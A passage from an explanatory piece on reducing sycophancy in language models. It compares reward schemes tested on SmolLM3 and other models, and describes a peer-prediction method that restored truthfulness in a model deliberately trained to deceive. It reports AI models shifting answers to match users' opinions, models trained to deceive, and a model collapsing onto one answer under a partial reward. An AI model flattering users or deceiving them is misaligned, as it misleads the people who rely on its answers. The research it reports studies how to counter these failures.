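The method worked less well on the four other models. Three showed little change on the same test. The fourth started giving the same answer with and without the user's opinion, so the researchers used an earlier version, which they chose by looking at the correct answers. A simpler method that trained on labeled examples reduced SmolLM3's changes to 1 percent with about one eightieth of the computation.

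It is also unclear why the method worked on SmolLM3. Rewarding only the accuracy of the predictions reduced the changes by 14 points, even though that part of the score does not depend on the answer given. Rewarding only surprising popularity made the model collapse onto one answer. Because all 64 responses come from the same model, the reward can at best bring out what that model has already learned.

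Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used a related idea with several models: an answer scores well if reading it helps another model predict what the rest will say. The reasoning is that people who know the truth can often guess others' mistakes, while people who are mistaken cannot guess what better-informed people know. They ranked answers by this score and used the best and worst as preference pairs for DPO. Training on these pairs restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when they deliberately trained it to deceive, even though the scoring model was about 60 times smaller. A mistake that all the models share could still score well, because it also helps predict their answers.

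It is unclear whether anyone has collected predictions alongside ordinary preference labels and trained an assistant on the result. In the café pair, suppose six raters choose the congratulation and four notice the rent. If their predictions match those in the Philadelphia example, the method selects the warning. But this depends on the four raters knowing something relevant. When raters differ only in taste, as with two equally funny jokes, being more popular than predicted doesn't make a joke better.
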